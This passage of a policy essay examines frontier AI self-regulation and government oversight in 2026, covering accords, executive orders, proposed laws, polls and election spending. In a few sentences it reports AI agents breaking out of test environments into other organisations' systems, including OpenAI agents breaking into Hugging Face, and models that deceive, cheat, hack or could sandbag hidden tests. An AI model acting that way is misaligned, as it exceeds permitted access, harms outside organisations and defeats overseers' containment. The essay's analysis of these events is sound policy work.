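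Anthropic similarly thinks the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate. This is a problem for Zuckerberg's defence of self-regulation, because the company with the best safety grade does not think it can manage the largest risks by regulating itself.

Competition has also affected smaller promises. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a separate report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July but did not publish a report until August. Even a delay of a few weeks matters, because a safety report can influence a decision to use a model only if it appears before people start using it.

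### What self-regulation has delivered

Even with these failures, outsiders know much more about frontier models than they would if companies had promised nothing. The leading companies now release most major models with a system card that describes the tests they ran and often includes embarrassing results. Since February 2024, OpenAI has regularly published reports on how criminals and governments misuse its models. Anthropic and OpenAI have also published detailed documents on how they want their models to behave, so users can compare a model's behaviour with its maker's intentions.

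Some of the safeguards have improved too. Anthropic says its policy led it to build the classifiers that block help with biological weapons, which it turned on in May 2025. It also says other companies have since adopted similar classifiers, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar frameworks within months of its own. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own influence, but the frameworks and classifiers exist, and no American law required them at the time.

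The Frontier Model Forum's members have agreed to tell each other about flaws in their safeguards, attempts to steal or manipulate their models, and dangerous new abilities. The Forum announced in February 2026 that members had shared information of all three kinds. It did not disclose which companies shared information or what they shared, so outsiders cannot tell whether this prevented any harm.

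Outside testing is now common among the leading companies, but its independence is limited. OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their testers, and the institute's reviewers found that almost no company let outsiders independently review its own safety evaluations. Testers also cannot make a company act on what they find. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that companies must also have a duty to fix the problems, or testing could become "a checkbox exercise". She spoke in September 2026, while the largest companies were discussing a joint body to test their models.

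Legislators have copied the frameworks, which is perhaps the most lasting result. GovAI credits them as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, which turns a voluntary promise into a form of co-regulation. The fine is small for a company like Anthropic, which investors have valued at $965 billion, and Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation is unclear.

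The fine also gives companies a reason to promise less. A lawyer who reads "we will pause" in a draft framework will probably suggest "we may consider pausing", because nobody can prove that a company failed to consider something. A legislature can prevent this by specifying what a framework must contain, as the EU's code of practice does to some extent.

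## What happened under voluntary rules in 2026

Throughout 2026, no federal law restricted when American companies could train or release a frontier model. California's law required large developers to publish safety frameworks but let them decide when to train and release their models. The year is therefore a useful test of what companies do when they can choose for themselves, although the federal government sometimes made these decisions for them.

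### Limited releases and the June order

In April Anthropic gave its Mythos model to a small group of large companies instead of putting it on general sale. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software, and the restriction gave those companies time to fix their own software before attackers had a similar tool. No law required the restriction, and Anthropic gave up sales to impose it. The restriction also left everyone outside the group less well protected, and LeCun attacked the decision for concentrating control.

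In an executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump then told several agencies to design, with AI developers, a voluntary framework for government testing of their models. The National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models were good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The tests would not cover whether a model could help with biological weapons or tended to escape human control.

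The order also stated that nothing in this scheme authorised a compulsory licence for new models. This gave companies limited protection, because the government had other powers. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to withdraw both models. It restored them on 1 July.

OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis on the legal site Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. That seems fair, since a company that has just seen a rival lose its two best products for 19 days will not treat an official request as optional.

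In early August the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to clear up confusion about the framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller laboratories were unhappy about the secrecy. There is good reason to keep hacking tests secret, because a developer could train a model to do badly on them. There is much less reason to hide the procedure, such as how long a review takes and who makes the decision. A small company that doesn't know these things cannot plan a release.

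### Calls to slow down

In July Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a frontier AI standards body modelled on FINRA, the American stockbrokers' self-regulator. It would be co-regulation, as FINRA is, if the law required companies to join and a government agency supervised it. If companies could leave whenever they disliked a finding, it would be closer to the Frontier Model Forum.

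On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

Employees have some power over AI companies because good researchers are scarce and can easily move to a rival. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few of them do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks people underestimate it. It probably works well for practices that cost little, but employees often own shares in their company, so they also lose money if it falls far behind.

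On 12 September, Amodei had called for a slowdown, for two reasons he gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had begun helping to build its successors, which could leave people unable to understand or control it if nobody held the process back. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He thought the pause that campaigners wanted in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to show the behaviour researchers needed to study. He compared studying them to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 could deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers could use the extra time to study that behaviour.

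Amodei's plan had three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Altman soon did the same for OpenAI.

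The other two steps needed governments, which were not interested. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook". He also notes that some people thought Amodei was advertising Anthropic before it went public, while others thought a slowdown was far too little.

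The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have let evaluators in but, to protect their trade secrets, have not given them the full access they promised. The nuclear utilities that inspected each other through INPO did not have this problem because they barely competed.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Amodei signed for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. "Super intelligence" was Trump's new name for AI, and that same day he ordered federal agencies to adopt it.

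The signatories agreed that each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, and they accepted four duties, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes almost in full. They set no dates until 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met company representatives. The dates below come from the White House statement about that meeting, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports and Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) quotes.

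| Duty accepted in September | Date set in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
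| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the repairs | "Aim" to hold a meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027 |

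The companies also agreed to meet regularly to improve their standards, and accepted that turning the four duties into law might eventually make sense.

The accord has no penalties. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* reports that no federal agency supervises compliance and no government scheme certifies it. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies understood they "have to self-police", according to WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a signatory might get into legal trouble for falsely claiming to have passed an audit, but probably not for just missing a deadline.

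This is close to the arrangement Zuckerberg had defended. Accelerationists have less reason to like it, even though it imposes no regulation. Andreessen had warned against a government-protected cartel of big companies, and six of the largest signed this agreement with the president and promised to keep meeting to write standards.

WSVN notes that the companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before, but some of it would be new. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored got zero for internal audits, so an internal team with real authority would be an improvement. A board committee could also help if its members are willing to delay a product, because the chief executive would have to explain a bad report to people who can replace him.

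In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. National Law Review makes the best case for the general approach. Companies know things about their models that regulators don't, and a law that prescribed every technical safeguard could soon be out of date. An outside auditor can check whether a company's controls work without the government having to design them.

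Much then depends on the auditors, but the accord leaves open who will choose them and what standards they will apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, an auditor who finds too many problems may lose the contract to one who finds fewer. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentator from the auditing firm A-LIGN asks for rules on auditors for this reason. The problem he describes is real, though his firm would benefit from such rules if it does careful work.

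The December dates make this worse, because companies have to hire an auditor a month before their minimum standards are due, and each company writes its own standards. The auditor may therefore have little to check the company against at first, and later only the standards the company chose. The chemical industry's auditors checked management systems, not results. An AI auditor could likewise confirm that a company has a process for containing its agents without finding out whether the agents can escape.

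Other critics wanted a law. In the Associated Press report that WSVN carried, Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that self-policing deserved so much trust and pointed to recent hacking incidents. Three signatories had just disclosed such incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports four cases at Anthropic alone in which Claude models left a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the danger, because the public bears the harm from unsafe decisions.

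The administration has not ruled out doing more. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, along with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and two other officials, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the group has 120 days to describe AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due around the start of February 2027.

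### New models and a leaked bill

Google and OpenAI limited the release of new models in October. But Google still released four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic had also continued to release advanced models after their leaders called for a slowdown.

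Limiting a model's release also does not necessarily slow research. Fewer people can misuse the model, but the company can still use it to build a stronger one. A limited release is therefore a large concession to someone who worries mainly about cyberattacks by criminals, but it may be no concession to someone who worries about AI improving itself.

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, The Next Web reported, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the bill would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite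 it.

It is hard to prove that harm from an AI model is imminent. Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, a government lawyer could not have shown that they were about to do it, and even afterwards the damage was far from catastrophic. A court applying this standard might stop a model only when it was too late to prevent the harm. The standard's advantage is that officials could not block a model merely because they disliked its developer.

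Congress had passed neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's bill by early December. VandeHei and Allen summed up the eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay as "no new laws, no real enforcement".

### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Amodei published the second part of his essay, with five principles for a federal law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out:

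1. **Risk assessments.** Companies would have to assess a new frontier model when they begin training it and when they begin using it internally, as well as when they release it. They would also have to publish serious incidents.
2. **Testing and audits.** A government agency, or a third party it had approved, would test models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the authorities could stop its release, training or internal use under clear procedures.
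3. **Embedded evaluators.** Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
4. **A waiting period.** A company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and an agency could extend the wait.
5. **Standards that rise with ability.** The authorities could stop the training or use of a model that was too capable for the safety and security measures around it.

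Amodei would make these federal rules a minimum and let states go further in most areas. Companies that obeyed the federal rules could still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. He wrote, in a passage thezvi quotes, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

The waiting period is the most original of the five. Claude already writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, so a better Claude can help produce its successor sooner. If a company finishes a much more capable model every six months, a 90-day wait would cut the time each model can work on its successor from 182 days to 92. It would also give human researchers three months to look for problems that the model might otherwise build into its successor. But the rule could be hard to apply, because a company might release many small improvements so that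 no single model counted as much more capable than the last.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had voluntarily postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, from November to January. It would use the delay of at least six weeks to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Smaller-scale research would continue. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes him as saying that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse, moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and begun moving more than 100 others.

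As an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, though it could use the model for safety research meanwhile. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require. The difference is a rough measure of how much longer a company will agree to wait when its rivals have to wait too.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A likely reason is that other companies and Anthropic's own researchers keep working in the meantime. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right because a delay can set one company back significantly against its rivals and still barely change when somebody builds a dangerous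 model. If every leading company had waited six weeks, the effect would presumably have been much larger.

The estimate leaves out how Anthropic uses the time. If six weeks of security work prevents the theft of the next model, the delay will have been worthwhile even if it does not slow the industry.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit intelligence

Altman and Brockman published a memo the same day, "People must remain in control of the future". They want to limit how much smarter than people AI can become, because even a perfectly aligned AI might be impossible to control if nobody could understand it. Society could relax the limits as safety methods improve. Before passing each new level of capability, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. For the first level, it would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model.

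To define the levels, OpenAI suggests using perplexity along with other tests, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the actual first word, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on for N words. A lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, so it is as uncertain as somebody choosing among four equally likely words. If it gave each correct word a probability of 1/2, its perplexity would be 2.

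Perplexity is useful to a regulator because a company can calculate it during training, before the model is used, and it is hard to cheat on if the test uses unpublished text. But two companies' figures are comparable only if they use the same text and count words the same way. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a limit based on perplexity alone could miss the abilities that matter most.

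OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) explains that shared standards are meant to keep more careful companies from falling behind. Much the same problem arises in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm that cannot see whether its rival has stopped may keep racing. OpenAI has started to address this by agreeing to publish its perplexity figures over time.

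Altman wrote that he loves "technological acceleration" but loves people more. A strict accelerationist would reject his limit, and so would LeCun, because it would restrict how models are developed and not just how they are used. Other industry leaders asked for government action around the same time. Hassabis endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global agreement to keep AI under human control, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

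### How much the companies' restraint proves

Defenders of self-regulation can fairly claim that companies behaved better in 2026 than some economic models of a race would predict. In the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, close competitors cut safety to stay ahead. Anthropic kept Mythos off general sale and postponed the training of its next model, and OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so engineers could work on security. No law required any of this, and most of it probably cost the companies money.

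But the restraint came mostly from the two companies that could delay with the least risk of falling behind. A company with a lead of a few months can spend six weeks on security and still be in front, while a company already behind would fall further back. Some of the restraint was also less voluntary than it looks. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to, and its pause in September followed a break-in by its own agents. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful models are no longer safe to release, so some of the products they held back may not have been ready to sell. Outsiders cannot easily check how much a company lost by delaying, or whether it would have been late anyway.

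The companies' own statements are a stronger reason not to rely on voluntary restraint. Anthropic and OpenAI did more than most of their rivals and still said that they needed common rules. Sacks answers that they want rules their smaller competitors cannot afford. That could explain their support for audits, which cost a small company proportionally more. It does not explain their support for the waiting period well, because a waiting period would slow the most advanced companies and give others a chance to catch up.

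But asking for a law places no burden on a company until Congress passes one, so the details of the bills it supports are better evidence of what it wants. The bill Anthropic was circulating in October was weaker than the principles Amodei published in November. He may have changed his mind in those six weeks, or Anthropic may have proposed what it thought Congress would accept. If Anthropic's next draft gives regulators the powers Amodei described, it will be harder to accuse him of asking for strict rules in public while negotiating for weaker ones in private.

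### The danger of government discretion

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei's principles include pages on how to align AI and none on how to align the officials who could switch it off, Freedom Bunker reports. The events of June make this worry reasonable. Within ten days of promising a voluntary system, the government had forced a company to withdraw its two best models, and in early November it was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information. An administration could use the same power to punish a company for its politics or to help a competitor.

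Verdon and Andreessen have warned about this kind of power for years, and the government's action against Anthropic in June is better evidence for their warning than anything they could cite in 2023. But it is poor evidence for having no AI law, because the government could already act using export controls. Without a law on frontier AI, companies were still subject to government control and had no public standard to meet or clear way to challenge a decision.

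A statute could require officials to publish their criteria, give written reasons and decide by a fixed date. Amodei asks for clear procedures, and Anthropic's draft would have required the government to go to court first. A compromise would let officials block a model immediately for a few weeks, then require them to convince a judge that it was dangerous, though not that catastrophe was imminent. The government could still have acted as quickly as it did in June, but it would have had to justify its decision.

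## Surveys, elections and lobbying: who should decide

Anthropic and OpenAI asked for common rules in 2026 because they doubted that competing companies could restrain themselves for long. Another objection to self-regulation, which would hold even if they could, is that most victims of a catastrophe caused by a frontier model would have had no say in building it. Voters can replace a legislator who misjudges that risk, but only a company's directors and shareholders can replace its chief executive.

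Technical skill does not answer this objection, because part of the decision is not technical. In Jones's model, the largest extinction risk worth taking depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses its value to people, and engineers have no special insight into that. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. A company that agreed could still have a reason to continue, such as keeping less careful rivals out of the lead, but it would be making the choice for eight billion people.

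The objection has limits. Drivers put strangers at risk every day without asking them, and people accept this partly because elected legislatures set the speed limit and can lower it. Accountability therefore doesn't require a public vote on every AI model, but it does require that officials who can be voted out have the power to set limits. Americans are also only about 4% of the world's population, so a US law would still leave most of the people at risk without a say. And a government that slows AI down decides for patients waiting for better medicine, many of them in other countries.

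### How OpenAI's internal check failed

OpenAI once tried to solve this problem inside the company. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit and in 2019 set up a for-profit subsidiary that limited investors' returns. Lawfare explains that the nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and was supposed to guarantee its mission of building AI that benefits all of humanity.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. Fan and Nguyen quote its explanation that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The other directors were Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Altman had earlier tried to remove Toner after she co-wrote a paper that criticised OpenAI's safety practices, according to OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI board member calls for audits of top AI companies*.

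More than 90% of the staff then threatened to quit. Microsoft had offered them jobs, and many owned shares they had expected to sell. Altman was chief executive again within days, and most of the board left. He rejoined the board within months.

In May 2024, Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist that AI companies can't be trusted to govern themselves and need outside regulation, as Business Insider reported. They had joined OpenAI's board hoping that the company's structure could be a model for others, but concluded that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure to make a profit. They also warned that badly written laws could burden small companies and protect large ones.

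Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the new board, rejected the former directors' account of events. A law firm hired by the new board found that the directors had lost trust in Altman, and that worries about the safety of OpenAI's products had not led to the firing. The crisis is therefore poor evidence that Altman was about to release something dangerous. It is better evidence that employees could overrule the board. The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman but had to reinstate him within a week, because the company was worth little without its employees, who were threatening to leave for Microsoft. Employees can lobby against a regulator's decision, but they cannot replace the regulator by threatening to quit.

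Verdon took the opposite lesson, that a few board members had too much power. He has a point, because nobody outside OpenAI had chosen them, and the public would have had no more control over the company if they had won. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, writes in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026) that AI laboratories need to make decisions in the public interest. OpenAI's directors already had that duty on paper, but the public had no way to enforce it.

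### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans do not trust AI companies to manage AI on their own. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. In a Quinnipiac University poll described in Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten humanity's existence.

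Support for regulation crosses party lines. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 3,526 registered voters, which ended on 5 October, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted stricter rules on AI, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) found that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little. Other surveys have put the question differently, including a 2025 Gallup survey described by Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, a Fox News poll described by Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, and Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026):

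| Source | Sample | What the survey asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | US adults, 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules? | Keep rules 80%, develop quickly 9% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 adults, February 2026 | How much confidence do you have in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly? | Not too much or none 59% |
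| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,330 adult citizens, February–March 2026 | Has the government done too much, too little or about the right amount to regulate AI? | Too little 65%, about right 26%, too much 8% |
| Balara | 1,002 registered voters, May 2026 | Should regulation put protecting the public interest or promoting innovation first? | Public interest 80%, innovation 19% |
| Verasight | 1,690 adults, June 2026 | Who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree over safety? | Government 49%, companies 16%, not sure 35% |
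| Claims Journal | 1,202 adults, September 2026 | Do you trust the leaders of AI companies? | Do not trust them 74% |
| The Straits Times | 1,277 adults, September 2026 | Is it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, or to stay ahead of the rest of the world? | Safely 73%, stay ahead 23% |

These surveys used different samples and methods, but all found that most people want more regulation. The results were less consistent on who should write it. In the Gallup survey, where people could choose both, 54% wanted the government to make the rules and 53% wanted companies to work together on shared ones. Only 16% wanted each company to make its own. In the Fox News poll, 54% assigned a great deal of responsibility to the technology industry and 51% to the federal government. The public therefore seems to dislike the self-regulation Zuckerberg defends, in which each company decides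 for itself, but many people would accept a joint body alongside the law.

The public also doubts the government. Pew found that 67% had little or no confidence in it to regulate AI effectively, more than the 59% who lacked confidence in companies. Between 2024 and 2026, distrust of the government on this issue fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. The presidency changed hands in between, so many people were probably judging the administration rather than whether any government could regulate AI effectively.

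Survey results also depend on how questions are worded. In Verasight's survey, 80% would let the federal government block an AI system "found to pose a risk", but that wording presented the risk as already established, and there was no "not sure" option. When Verasight asked who should decide if the government and a company disagree about safety, and let people say they weren't sure, only 49% chose the government. When people were asked whether they trusted Anthropic or the government more to judge whether a particular model was safe, 56% said they did not know enough about the dispute to have an opinion.

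The polls also don't measure what people would give up. It is easy to choose "more slowly" without having to picture the effects of a delay. In the Annenberg survey, 57% expected AI to be good for medical research. Some of them might want fewer rules if the question mentioned a cancer drug arriving two years late, or more rules if it mentioned a cyberattack on their hospital. The surveys are good evidence that Americans would not choose to leave AI to each company's judgement, but weak evidence for any particular law.

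### The fight over state laws

The first big test came in August 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by the state senator Scott Wiener. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's firm opposed the bill. Anthropic won some amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

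Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than on whether anyone used them for something risky, which is close to LeCun's argument. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill that Wiener had also written.

Opponents of state regulation then turned to preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Although Republicans controlled both chambers, the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban. The opposition was smaller than that margin suggests, because some senators who wanted the ban, including its main sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it once it was clear they had lost.

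On 11 December 2025 Trump tried to get a similar result without Congress by signing an executive order. In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and he threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act within two weeks, and Illinois passed its own law the following summer.

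One democratic argument for preemption is that frontier companies sell the same model everywhere, so California's rules affect Texans who have no vote in California. In the Annenberg survey, 52% wanted the federal government rather than the states to take the lead. But this argument supports replacing state laws with a federal one. The 2025 ban would have removed the state laws without replacing them, leaving no elected representatives in charge.

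### Leading the Future and its rivals

In August 2025 a group of investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited money on elections but cannot give it to candidates). *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the network copied the cryptocurrency industry's approach of punishing hostile candidates and rewarding friendly ones in both parties. In Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*, one of its strategists described its candidates as people who understand "the need for a national regulatory framework on AI".

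Leading the Future's main opponent, Public First, wants stricter rules and also gets its money from the AI industry. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave half of the $80 million raised by one of Public First's committees. The spending and results below are from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) and date from when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

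| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter oversight |
| Major funders | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

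Leading the Future won 85% of its races and Public First won 59%, but these figures are weak evidence of influence, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats and would have won anyway. HR NEWS cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested races in the general election.

The network's best-known success was the defeat of Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary in June. Public First spent nearly twice as much on the other side, so money alone doesn't explain why he lost. The campaign may still have frightened other legislators, who would not want $8 million spent against them. The network also lost donations over the campaign. After a backlash from OpenAI's staff, Greg Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million, and Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic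 donor, said he would not donate again.

The money did not always buy agreement, either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then endorsed state AI regulation. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* describes the group's most embarrassing failure, in a South Carolina Senate race that Republicans normally win easily.

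This spending is awkward for both sides of the argument about accountability. If elections are supposed to control AI companies, it matters that AI companies and their investors pay for much of the campaigning about AI. Anthropic may sincerely want stricter rules, but its money gives it more say over them than an ordinary voter has.

### How far AI moved votes in November

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November 2026, and voters favoured restricting data centres in almost every local measure on the issue. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counted 47 such measures. The side favouring restrictions won 46 of them, with a median vote of about 77%. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, uses a narrower count in which the same side won 40 of 41.

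It is much less clear that AI decided the elections for Congress. In NBC's exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But voters gave this rating readily, with 90% saying the same of government corruption and 89% of the cost of living. When the pollster TrueDot.ai asked people in late October to name their single most important issue, 3% chose data centres, which came 14th out of 15. The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found AI in last place, at 1%.

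TrueDot also ran an experiment that helps explain the gap. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and then asked only those who said yes how much. In that half, only 33% reported any influence. OpenAI paid for the survey, which is a reason to check its other findings against those of other pollsters, but because the sample was split at random, the wording is the only likely cause of the 24-point difference.

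Two pieces of evidence suggest a larger effect. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults in which opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after allowing for party, ideology and demographics. But Trump loudly supported data centres, so some people may have turned against them because they already disliked him. Reason, a libertarian magazine, favours data centres, but its *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that voters punished Republicans over the issue. The article acknowledges that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not, and suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, which left Democrats with little to attack.

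AI therefore probably moved some votes, but not enough to explain the result. Votes against data centres also don't show what voters think about frontier AI. In TrueDot's survey, 23% named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centres, compared with 15% who named harms from AI. Lundry found that voters were far less enthusiastic about process rules that did not mention data centres, which averaged 51%. None of the measures was about whether companies should have to test their models.

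The local votes may still slow AI. Newcomer cites an estimate that the average data centre now takes 33% longer to build because of public opposition and problems such as grid connection delays. Blocking construction is an odd way to regulate a dangerous technology, since a company that cannot build in Ohio can train the same model elsewhere with no extra safeguards.

### "An elected government chose light regulation"

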